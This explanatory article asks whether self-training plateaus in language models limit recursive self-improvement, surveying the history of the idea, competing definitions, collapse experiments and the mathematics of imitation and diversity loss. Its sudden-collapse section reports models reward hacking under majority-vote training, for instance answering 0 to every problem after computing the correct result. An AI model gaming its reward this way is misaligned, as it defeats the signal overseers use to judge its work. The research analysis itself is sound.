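# Whether self-training plateaus limit recursive self-improvement

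## What are self-training, plateaus and recursive self-improvement?

Self-training means training an AI model on outputs that it, or an earlier version of it, produced. Recursive self-improvement is the older and broader idea that AI could help build more capable AI, which could then help build the next. Researchers have tried self-training many times on language models, the programs behind chatbots, and performance usually improves for a few rounds, then plateaus or declines. They disagree about whether this pattern bears on recursive self-improvement. Some think it suggests that no system can get very far by learning from itself, and so doubt that AI could improve itself rapidly. Others blame the particular methods, or argue that AI systems doing AI research form a different kind of feedback loop.

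### One round of self-training

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Repeated attempts at the same question can therefore produce different answers, and self-training uses that variation.

Suppose the question is "What is the average speed of a train that covers 180 kilometres in two and a half hours?" The right answer is 72 kilometres an hour. One round goes as follows, with invented numbers.

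1. The model writes eight worked solutions. Three end in 72, four end in 90 (they drop the half hour), and one ends in 450 (it multiplies where it should divide).
2. A verifier, meaning whatever scores a candidate answer, compares each result with an answer key. Three solutions pass.
3. The researchers keep those three and throw the other five away.
4. A training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the three surviving solutions become more probable.

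A real round covers thousands of problems. The next round starts from the updated model, which now reaches 72 more often and may solve a problem it had always failed before. Many current systems replace the keep-or-discard rule with reinforcement learning, which raises or lowers the probability of each sampled answer according to its score. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits one version, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics. It works on problems whose answers a program can mark as right or wrong.

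The result depends heavily on the verifier. If the researchers had no answer key, they might treat the model's most frequent answer as correct. In the example that answer is 90, so the round would keep four wrong solutions and make the model more confident in its mistake. They might instead ask the model to grade each solution. This assumes the model is better at judging answers than at producing them, and the size of this advantage is called the solver-verifier gap.

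### What a plateau looks like

After each round, researchers test the model on held-out problems, which were not used in training, and plot the score against the number of rounds. In a typical curve (again with invented numbers), the score might start at 40% and go to 52%, 58%, 60%, 60% and 59%. It rises quickly at first and is roughly flat from the third round on. The plateau is the point after which further rounds bring little or no gain on held-out problems.

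The cause of a plateau can't be determined from its shape alone. The model may never find correct solutions to the remaining problems, leaving no new ones to train on. The verifier may be accepting wrong answers. Or the outputs may have become so similar that training on another round of them teaches the model nothing. Researchers call severe cases model collapse, in which a model loses rare content, diversity and accuracy over generations of training on model outputs.

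Two further measurements help tell these cases apart. The first is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The table shows results on a made-up test of four problems before and after some rounds of self-training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, chance that one answer is right | 50% | 95% |
| Problem B | 50% | 95% |
| Problem C | 20% | 60% |
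| Problem D | 10% | 0% |
| pass@1 (average over the four) | 33% | 63% |
| pass@10 (average over the four) | 89% | 75% |

Problem D explains the last row. Before training, the chance that ten tries all fail is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so ten tries solve the problem 65% of the time. After training, ten tries never solve it. Training nearly doubled the model's single-try score but lowered its ten-try score. All the gains came on problems the model could already solve some of the time. Researchers call this sharpening, which means raising the probability of answers the model could already produce without adding new ones.

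Output entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) analyses repeated self-training using the standard formula, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible outputs. If a model gives four answers with equal probability, the entropy is 2 bits (taking logarithms to base 2). If it gives one answer 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Low entropy is useful when the favoured answer is right, but it leaves very little variety to select from in the next round.

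### Closed, externally checked and research loops

In a closed loop, the model generates the training data and judges how good it is. For example, in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Meta, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, grades them, and trains on its own preferences.

In an externally checked loop, the model produces the candidates, but something independent of it determines which ones succeed. A program that learns Go by playing against itself generates essentially all of its own games, but the rules and the winning condition stay fixed however the program changes. Zenil and colleagues therefore do not count such self-play as closed. They treat mathematics with a proof checker the same way, since the checker rejects an invalid step however confident the model was. The train problem with its answer key is also externally checked. Much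 of what is called self-training is therefore not closed.

In a research loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, code, data and experiments that engineers use to build the next AI system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a small example. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. This work produces a faster training program, whereas self-training produces text for a model to imitate. The speedup doesn't change the model that found it, but it benefits a later model if engineers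 use the faster code.

Terminology varies between papers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls a loop "closed" when no human reviews the changes, so an unattended system with a proof checker would qualify. Elsewhere, "closed" can mean that the loop has no independent check at all. The survey also reserves "verifier" for scorers with a guarantee of soundness, such as proof checkers, and calls all other scorers "judges".

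### The history of the idea

The idea that machines might improve themselves past human ability is about as old as computing. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism, which he named the "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

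The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its origin as unclear, but credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularising it in work from 2001 onwards, and says he plausibly coined it. Yudkowsky had in mind a "seed AI" that understands its own design well enough to rewrite it. For example, if such a system invents a better algorithm for storing its memories, it can install that algorithm in itself and tackle the next problem with an improved mind.

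Critics objected early to Good's word "unquestionably". J. Storrs Hall pointed out in 2007 that a mind able to build its equal might not be able to improve itself without limit. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers identified the missing premise, the "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

People also discussed stalls in self-improvement long before anyone trained a language model on its own text. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, argued that a process applied to itself should either flatline or improve explosively ("FOOM"), with almost no chance of progress at a human-looking pace. One of the flatlining cases was an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. It runs faster after being applied to its own code once, but applying it again brings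 no further gain.

Five years later, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) recast the question as one about returns on reinvestment and compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction in a pile of uranium dies down or grows depending on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. For AI, k would be the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement produces. If k is below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle"; if it is slightly above one, a gradual "combustion"; and if it is far above one, an explosion.

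The argument that self-improvement would fizzle out supposes that an amount of work w yields a return of only log(w), which the AI then reinvests. If w is 1,000 and the logarithm is base 10, the first return is 3, the next is 3.0013, and later returns hardly change. Yudkowsky presented this as one position in the debate. The argument for an explosion was that an AI could put its gains into a bigger and faster brain, which humans have not been able to do so far.

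Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveyed kinds of self-improving software and their computational limits. By 2025 the discussion had shifted to AI companies and their research staff. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, for example, asked whether automating AI research could produce a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI becomes dramatically more capable through better software alone. In June 2026 Favaro and Clark reported from inside a leading AI company that AI was already speeding up its own development.

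### Competing definitions

The idea took on more meanings as it moved from speculation into company reports. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) collected the terms that authors have used since 1965 and found that most never caught on beyond their inventors. "Recursive self-improvement" did, but people don't agree on what it means. In a July note, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, groups users of the term by how much they require of the feedback from model capabilities to model improvements.

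The loosest definition of recursive self-improvement counts any feedback. METR attributes this definition to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and the discussion forum LessWrong. By this definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, and it is not unique to AI, since people have always used tools to make better tools.

The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Favaro and Clark require an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and add that nobody has reached that point. Clark has also used the term for both a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor alone, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity compounds.

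Progress in a fully automated laboratory might still slow down if each new idea is harder to find than the last, a point Cunningham and colleagues make against Good. Progress might also accelerate while people still choose the research directions. Cunningham and colleagues therefore drop the disputed term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. Whether this happens depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. For example, if models that are 1% more capable raise the pace of algorithmic discovery by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5. Elasticities also affect takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it.

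Other authors distinguish kinds of self-improvement by what changes. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, a forum post, describes an "easy" kind, in which AI systems replace human researchers and build other, better AI, and a "hard" kind, in which a single AI alters its own architecture but keeps its memories and goals. Chen and colleagues use the term "bounded self-refinement" for improvement against a fixed outside standard, and nearly all of the papers they surveyed fall into this category. Open-ended recursive self-improvement, in their sense, requires the system to revise the standard as well.

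### The disputed argument

The argument from self-training plateaus to a limit on self-improving AI has four steps.

1. Self-training loops plateau.
2. The cause is learning from one's own outputs, and not some defect of the methods tried so far.
3. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which a system learns from its own outputs.
4. Therefore recursive self-improvement will plateau too.

Salvaggio offers a popular version, comparing a sealed self-improving system to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise. Popular descriptions also make step 3 look natural. Der Spiegel (2026), for instance, introduced the idea by contrasting today's models, which improve only with external input such as training data, with future ones that could set their own goals and optimise themselves.

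How much the conclusion rules out depends on how recursive self-improvement is defined. It would be more than enough to rule out Lambert's version, which requires super-exponential growth, because even steady progress at a constant percentage rate falls short of that. If the term means full automation, the conclusion still allows for an AI that builds its own successor but whose successors then stop getting better.

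People who see plateaus as a fundamental limit accept every step. They think that training a model on its own outputs inherently causes plateaus, and that a better training method will at best delay them.

Defenders of the fixable-method reading reject step 2. They attribute plateaus to specific weaknesses, such as an unreliable verifier, too few suitably hard problems or a collapse in the variety of outputs, and expect performance to improve again once the weakness is fixed. Some evidence also narrows step 1, the claim that these loops plateau. Chen and colleagues report that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they cannot.

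People who regard AI research as a different kind of loop reject step 3. They argue that a research loop changes algorithms and training code, and tests the changes by running experiments whose results the model does not decide. Someone can reject step 3 and still doubt that progress will be rapid. Zenil and colleagues, who argue mathematically that a closed loop has no built-in direction of improvement, call it a "tempting identification" to see the beginnings of recursive self-improvement in repeated self-training. But they also think an intelligence explosion is not near, because in their view it would require systems that build explicit models of how things work and test them against something outside themselves.

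## What happens to models over repeated rounds of self-training?

Step 1 of that argument, that self-training loops plateau, groups together three different outcomes. The score can level off and stay near its best value, or it can decline a little in each round. A model that has been improving can also collapse, with its answers becoming useless within a short stretch of training. Many papers use "collapse" for both of the last two outcomes, although a loss of two points and a model that answers every question with 0 probably have different causes.

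### Levelling off

Wu, Li and Liu (*Progress or Regress?*, 2025) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights (LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B) for five rounds on each of four tasks: school arithmetic (the GSM8K test), competition mathematics (MATH), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and short programs (MBPP). In round one the models learned from the solutions that came with each dataset. In later rounds each model wrote 50 answers to every training question, and the researchers compared them with the dataset's answers, so the loop had an external check. They then trained the model on its correct answers (supervised fine-tuning), on pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), or with the two methods in alternation.

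Scores generally rose and then flattened, or dipped slightly, after four or five rounds. The largest gain came from LLaMA-2-7B, which went from 41.6% to 53.9% on GSM8K with fine-tuning alone. On MBPP, the same method added 0.4 to 2.4 points, depending on the model.

Other abilities got worse while these scores went up. Wu and colleagues examined Mistral-7B more closely and found that its answers to a given question, both right and wrong, grew more alike in wording, in meaning and, on GSM8K, in the equations they used. They also tested GSM8K-trained models on algebra problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell with fine-tuning and with the alternating method. It rose with DPO, but the gain came from easier problems, and the gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened.

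The researchers then tested whether later models solved anything new. They took the problems that a later model got right and the round-one model had got wrong, and gave the round-one model up to 64 tries at each. It solved nearly all of them, which looks like sharpening. The result means little for CommonsenseQA, because each question has five options and 64 varied guesses will usually include the right one. It is stronger evidence for mathematics, where a lucky guess is much less likely.

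Similar curves appear in quite different tasks. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) trains a model to turn plain-language requests into spreadsheet formulas. On a test set unlike its training data, exact matches with the reference formula rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over four rounds, then levelled off at 68.9% and 69.2% in the next two. The formulas the model wrote for its own training kept improving (syntax errors fell from 4.6% to 1.8%), so worsening data can't explain this plateau.

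*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports four training runs with different random seeds, all using an automatic verifier. In every run, the model improved less in the second round than in the first. On average, the second-round gain was about a quarter of the first-round gain on the easier of two problem sets, and a little over half on the harder one.

Closed loops can level off too. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a small Google model, gemma-3-4b, trained without an answer key on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had up to eight. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 44.1% over three rounds, but the gains shrank with successive rounds. A single round of training with correct answers reached 46.6%. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training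 for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), in which three small models learn together, reports the same pattern, with mild fluctuations near the peak and no collapse.

### Gradual decline

The choice of training examples can determine whether performance levels off or declines over repeated rounds. *Better, Faster* (2026) compares several methods over five rounds on medical exam questions, using Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Performance with two established methods, STaR and ReST-EM, improved at first and then declined, possibly because the model overfitted to problems it found easy. A variant that collected more of the hard problems kept improving, though by less each round.

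Models decline sooner when nobody selects their outputs. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) asked why some papers report self-improvement and others report collapse. They noticed that the papers reporting collapse mostly used very small models and took whatever text came out, while those reporting improvement used capable models, crafted prompts and filters. They therefore trained a capable model on its own unselected outputs.

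The researchers used the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models whose original training text is public. In each of three rounds, the current model generated a billion tokens, and the researchers continued its pretraining (the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text) on that output alone. In some runs the model generated each text without a prompt, and in others it continued a snippet of 3 or 64 tokens from the original training data.

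The average score over six benchmarks fell in every round of all six runs. The 7B model fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on the prompts, and the 13B model fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Perplexity on the original training text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, ended higher in every run. Losses varied by benchmark. With empty prompts, the 7B model lost 3 points on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, but only 0.4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

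To test whether further training alone caused the decline, Nakamura and colleagues also trained the models on a billion tokens from OLMo-2's second-stage pretraining corpus. One round of this raised the 7B model's average to 60.6, whereas one round on its own text lowered it to 59.7. The 13B model's average stayed at 65.3 after training on the real corpus and fell to 64.5 after training on its own text. The self-generated text also got worse over successive rounds. GPT-4o judged the 7B model's unprompted text to be better training material than the original corpus in 11% of comparisons in the first round and 1.4% in the third.

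The researchers also tested a filter, though only for one round and only on the 7B model. They had the model write three times as much text as they needed, then kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. Keeping the middle third left the average at 59.9, where it began, so this filter may have prevented the loss without producing any gain.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is inherent in naive self-training, and that successful pipelines owe their gains to the human intelligence built into them. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. None of their runs used task-specific prompts or checked answers for correctness, so they didn't test what makes the successful pipelines work. The declines they found were small, about two points at most after three rounds.

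Benchmarks can miss changes in a model's writing. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, ran an unselective loop for longer on five smaller models, from GPT-2 (124 million weights) to Pythia-2.8B. Each generation wrote 3,000 short texts and then trained on all of them, with no human text. Liu tracked 17 features of the writing over eleven generations, including the original model.

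In GPT-2, connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled in frequency, and em-dashes rose by 29%. Question marks fell by 92%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. Standard measures of complexity still rose, because the model strung together longer words and clauses instead of nesting clauses. This pattern disappeared when Liu trained GPT-2 on fresh human text in each generation.

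Liu attributes the loss to the number of grammatical commitments a structure needs. If a model gets each commitment right with probability p, its chance of completing a structure with d commitments is p^d. When p is 0.9, the model completes a structure with one commitment 90% of the time and a structure with three 73% of the time. The next generation then trains on text that has too few structures with many commitments, and produces even fewer of them.

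The results from the larger models only partly support this. In Pythia-2.8B, the surface features grew by 345% on average, but the two deepest groups hardly changed (−3% and +4%). In Pythia-1.4B, question marks became more common. Across the five models, features that need less grammar tended to do better, but only GPT-2 showed a clear, broad loss of deep syntax, and even there the link between depth and decay was not statistically significant. Liu also started every text with a declarative opening, which probably exaggerates the loss of questions.

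Models can also improve for several rounds before declining. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran ten generations with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each generation, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on 50,000 passages from the previous generation, so only the data carried over. They measured compositionality, which is how much sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. With no filter, the correlation between similarity in meaning and similarity in structure rose to 0.47 over three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping the 70% of passages that a larger model scored highest sustained compositionality, but keeping a random 70% did not.

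### Sudden collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used reinforcement learning with the model's own majority vote in place of an answer key. Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated 32 answers to each problem. Answers that matched the most common result received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. Each round covered only 16 problems, after which the model was updated and generated the answers for the next vote.

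The researchers tried this method on three sets of training problems and tested each run on competition problems it had not trained on. Accuracy rose at first, peaking at about twice that of the original model with all three sets. With two of them, the peak roughly matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers. With DAPO, the largest set at 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while a control run with correct answers kept improving. Training on the MATH problems also collapsed when it continued for more than two passes through the data.

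As accuracy fell, the reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. This is reward hacking, in which a model maximises its reward without doing the task the reward should measure. Majority voting makes this easy because it rewards agreement. If 20 of the 32 answers agree, the average reward is 20/32, or about 0.63, even when those 20 are correct. If the model answers 0 to every problem, all 32 agree and the average is 1.

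Other groups have seen the same thing. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions by majority vote, came to give 0 as its final answer to every problem. In one example, it calculated the correct amount of sugar for a solution, 68.4 grams, then answered 0 and received full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three Qwen models trained on MATH by majority vote.

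Shafayat and colleagues also found ways to prevent the collapse. In one test, the original model voted once on every problem, and the researchers stored those votes as fixed labels. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy, which suggests that the collapse came from letting the model keep relabelling its own data as it changed. Restricting training to the easiest third of the DAPO problems also prevented reward hacking through three passes.

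With only the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the same method levelled off instead. Reinforcement learning of this kind strengthens an answer in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average for that problem. Once all 32 answers to a problem agreed, each had a reward of 1, which was also the average, so the model stopped changing. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that a large training set prevents this plateau because fresh problems keep pushing the model towards agreement until it learns the shortcut of giving the same answer to every problem.

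### Crescent's gain from a closed loop

In *The Self-Improvement Paradox*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a clear gain from a self-training loop in which the model writes both the questions and the answers. In their method, called Crescent, a chat model writes mathematical word problems and rewrites any that are too similar to earlier ones. It answers each problem five times, and the researchers fine-tune it on each problem paired with its most common answer.

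With 75,000 such pairs, Llama3-8B-Instruct improved from 34.5% to 63.3% on GSM8K when the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt also contained five worked examples, it improved only from 75.8% to 77.6%. The original model could already solve most of these problems with examples to follow, and much of the larger gain probably came from bringing out that ability. Sun and colleagues interpret the gain more favourably. They had GPT-4o classify the 453 newly solved problems, and it attributed 86% to better reasoning and 14% to a cleaner answer format. But this classification doesn't show whether five examples would also have fixed the original model's mistakes.

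Training didn't damage the model's other abilities much, since its scores on five non-mathematical benchmarks changed by less than two points. Selection was essential. The five-example score dropped to 73.0% without the majority vote and to 71.1% without the rewriting of near-duplicates. Both are below the original model's score, which fits the damage that Nakamura and colleagues saw from unselected text.

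Crescent ran for a single round, so its results can't show whether the gains would continue over more rounds. Accuracy stopped improving once the training set passed 75,000 questions, even when the researchers doubled it to 150,000, which hints that they might not. The process also wasn't fully self-contained, because people wrote the opening prompt and a separate small model measured how similar the questions were.

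### How the experiments differ

The table compares the six studies by what they trained on and how they chose it.

| Study | Rounds | Training data in each round | Filter | Who scored the outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | 3 | New text replaces the old | None in the main runs | Nobody | Gradual decline |
| Liu | 10 after the original model | New text replaces the old | None | Nobody | Surface features grow; deep syntax shrinks in GPT-2 |
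| Guo and colleagues | 10, each from the original model | New text replaces the old | None, random 70% or best 70% | A larger model, for the best 70% | Rise, then decline unless the best 70% is kept |
| Wu and colleagues | 5, the first on supplied solutions | Same questions, new answers | Correct answers, or correct–incorrect pairs | The dataset's answers | Levelling off, with losses in diversity and on harder problems |
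| Shafayat and colleagues | Continuous, over hundreds of steps | New answers at each step | None; the reward does the selecting | The changing model's majority vote | Rise, then sudden collapse in long runs |
| Sun and colleagues | 1 | One batch of questions and answers | Rewriting of near-duplicates | The original model's majority vote | Gain |

The five studies that went beyond a single round tested self-training under harsh conditions. They replaced old outputs with new ones and didn't mix human-written text or solutions back in during later rounds. Liu cites a 2024 finding by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that keeping real data alongside synthetic data can mitigate collapse. The mathematics of diversity loss also depends on whether real data is kept.

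The results also seem to vary with how outputs are scored. Performance levelled off when the model was graded against an answer key, declined when nobody scored the outputs, and collapsed when the model being trained scored its own outputs for long enough. But the studies differ in models, tasks and training methods, so the comparison can only suggest that scoring is the cause. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026), researchers have still not settled when training without correct answers works.

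### What the experiments can't show

All of these models are small next to the leading systems of 2026, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might behave differently. Their results give no sign that size helps, since the 13B model lost more points than the 7B model under each kind of prompt. However, the 13B runs also used a 50% higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. The evidence for sudden collapse is even narrower, because every example above comes from the Qwen family.

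Most of the experiments also stopped early, which can change the conclusion. If Guo and colleagues had stopped after three generations, they would have reported that self-training makes language more compositional. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes a similar reversal with two small models, OPT-125M and GPT-2. With the same total amount of data, training a single model worked best for the first two or three rounds, but over ten rounds, dividing the data among four models worked better.

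Short runs also make it hard to extrapolate a plateau. In the four runs with an automatic verifier, the second round gained about a quarter as much as the first on the easier problems. If gains kept shrinking by that factor, all later rounds together would add only about a third of what the second round added. But two rounds are too few to show that the factor stays the same, and gains shrank more slowly on the harder problems.

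The results also depend on the training recipe, and most studies tried only one or two. In *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 ended up repeating itself after extended training on its own output, and the learning rate strongly affected how soon this happened. Fixed labels, easier problems and better filters each changed the result in the experiments above. The controls with human text and correct answers show that a model's own outputs were worse training material under the same recipe. But step 2 of the argument needs every way of selecting those outputs to fail, and the controls can't show that. People chose the training algorithm in all of these experiments, so none tested a loop in which an AI system improves the algorithm itself.

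## Is there a proof that learning from one's own outputs must stall?

These experiments can't establish that every form of self-training must plateau, but a mathematical proof could. The strongest attempt is a paper by Zenil and colleagues that first appeared in January 2026. Many readers took it as a proof that AI can't improve itself without a steady supply of human data. By September, Zenil and colleagues had rewritten the paper and withdrawn two of its claims. The remaining results cover the narrower case of a model that learns to imitate its own outputs when nothing selects the good ones.

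### Why imitation has no direction

Language models usually learn by minimising log loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to text that appears in its training data. Suppose a model gives each possible output x the probability Q(x), and its successor gives it R(x). If the successor trains on the first model's outputs, its average loss is −Σ Q(x) log R(x), which can be rewritten as

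H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the first model's entropy, which does not depend on the successor. D(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/R(x)). It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise, so the best possible successor by this measure is an exact copy of the first model.

In the train problem, for example, the model answered 72 (correctly) in three of eight tries, 90 in four and 450 in one. A successor with those same probabilities has a loss of 1.41 bits. A much better successor, which gives the correct answer 90% of the time and each wrong answer 5% of the time, has a loss of 2.76 bits, so training would push it back towards its predecessor's mistakes.

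Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so the successor will differ a little from its predecessor. But nothing in the objective makes the successor better, and in the OLMo-2 experiment it was slightly worse.

This result depends on the successor training on everything its predecessor writes. If a filter keeps only the solutions that end in 72, the same log loss pushes the successor to answer 72 every time instead of matching its predecessor's distribution. In this example, filtering by majority vote would push it towards a wrong answer.

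### How resampling loses diversity

An exact copy would at least preserve the diversity of the model's outputs, but each round can use only a finite sample of them. Zenil and colleagues calculate how much diversity this loses. They measure diversity as the probability that two random outputs differ, V = 1 − Σ q², where q is the probability of each output. For example, four equally likely answers have a diversity of 0.75.

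Suppose the model writes N outputs, and the next model reproduces the frequencies in that sample exactly. Now draw two outputs from the new model. There is a 1/N chance that both trace back to the same item in the sample, in which case they match. Otherwise they trace back to two separate outputs of the old model, which differ with probability V. The expected diversity of the new model is therefore

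(1 − 1/N) × V.

Each round removes, on average, 1/N of the remaining diversity. With N = 100, about 37% of the original diversity (0.99^100) remains after 100 rounds. Population geneticists use the same formula for the random loss of gene variants in small populations.

Rare outputs are the most likely to disappear. An output with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. If it is absent, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and it never comes back.

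The process is not biased toward right or wrong answers. Each output's expected frequency stays the same from round to round, although its actual frequency varies. If the sample size stays fixed, one output eventually has all the probability, and each output's chance of being that one equals its starting probability. In the train problem, the model would have a 37.5% chance of ending up always answering 72, a 50% chance of always answering 90, and a 12.5% chance of always answering 450. Accuracy averaged over many runs would still be 37.5%, so diversity can vanish without average accuracy falling.

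Diversity also doesn't have to vanish if the sample grows fast enough. With 4 outputs in the first round, 9 in the second, 16 in the third and so on, the share of diversity remaining is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which never falls below one half.

For samples of realistic size, the formula predicts too slow a loss of diversity to explain the observed plateaus. Losing half the diversity takes about 0.69 × N rounds, where N is the sample size. That is 69 rounds for a sample of 100 and nearly 700,000 for a sample of a million. Wu and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question, and at that size random resampling removes only 2% of the diversity per round. Their models' answers became more alike mainly for other reasons, presumably including the choice of which answers to train on. The formula also assumes that a model can't produce anything missing from its sample, but language models generalise.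 Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that their equations isolate mechanisms and don't simulate the training of a leading model.

An earlier version of the paper extended the argument to groups of models that train on one another's outputs. Such a group loses diversity more slowly but still learns only from itself, so errors that its members share go uncorrected. This fits the experiment in which dividing the data among four small models beat training a single one over ten rounds, though ten rounds are too few to show how the group would perform in the long run.

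### The limit on information

The remaining result is a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality. It uses mutual information, written I(X;Y), which is how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Suppose someone flips a fair coin in a closed room and sends out a note that reports the result correctly 90% of the time. The note carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coin. A clerk then copies the note, also with 90% accuracy. The copy is right 82% of the time and carries about 0.32 bits. A more careful clerk could preserve all 0.53 bits, but no copy could carry more.

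In a closed loop, the original training data are the only source of information about the world, because each later model learns only from the outputs of earlier ones. If the original data leave a question open, such as the result of an experiment that nobody has run, later models can only guess at the answer, however much text they write about it.

Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a toy test. They chose 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a sequence of zeros and ones, and gave a program the first eight digits of each sequence. Over 14 rounds, the program collected more digits and revised its guess about the rule. In the closed version, it generated each new digit itself from its current best guess. By the end, it predicted later digits with 53.8% accuracy, barely better than chance, and identified one rule out of 48. When it received true digits from random positions instead,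 it reached 99.0% accuracy and identified 42 rules. When it could choose the positions, it identified all 48 and needed fewer rounds on average.

In all three versions, the program's guess agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so agreement didn't show which loops were improving. That is a useful warning, but as a test of self-training, the experiment was bound to come out this way. A digit the program generates from its own best guess can never contradict that guess, and the successful versions received new facts, not just a judgement on the program's own attempts. The experiment also didn't involve language models.

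### How much outside data is enough?

Few real training loops are completely sealed, so it matters how much outside data it takes to change these results. Zenil and colleagues use a simple mixing model. In each round, a share α of the training data comes from an outside source P, such as human text, and the rest comes from the current model Q. If the successor fits the mixture perfectly, then

new Q − P = (1 − α) × (old Q − P).

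A round with 10% outside data therefore removes 10% of the remaining error, where error is the difference between the model and the outside source. The fraction of the original error left after many rounds is the product of the factors (1 − α), where α is the share of outside data in each round.

Whether a system collapses as α shrinks towards zero depends on how fast α shrinks. Earlier versions of the paper assumed that a self-improving system would come to rely almost entirely on its own outputs, so that α would shrink towards zero, and concluded that the system would then collapse. The table compares α = 1/(t+2) with α = 1/(t+2)², where t is 0 in the first round, 1 in the second, and so on.

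| Round | Outside share, 1/(t+2) | Error left | Outside share, 1/(t+2)² | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.83% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.0098% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.0001% | 50.05% |

The share of outside data shrinks to zero under both schedules. With the slower schedule, the fraction of the initial error left is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which goes to zero because neighbouring terms cancel. With the faster one, it is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which levels off at one half. Many tiny corrections can therefore remove the initial error completely, but as long as no round uses outside data alone, this happens only if the shares add up to infinity.

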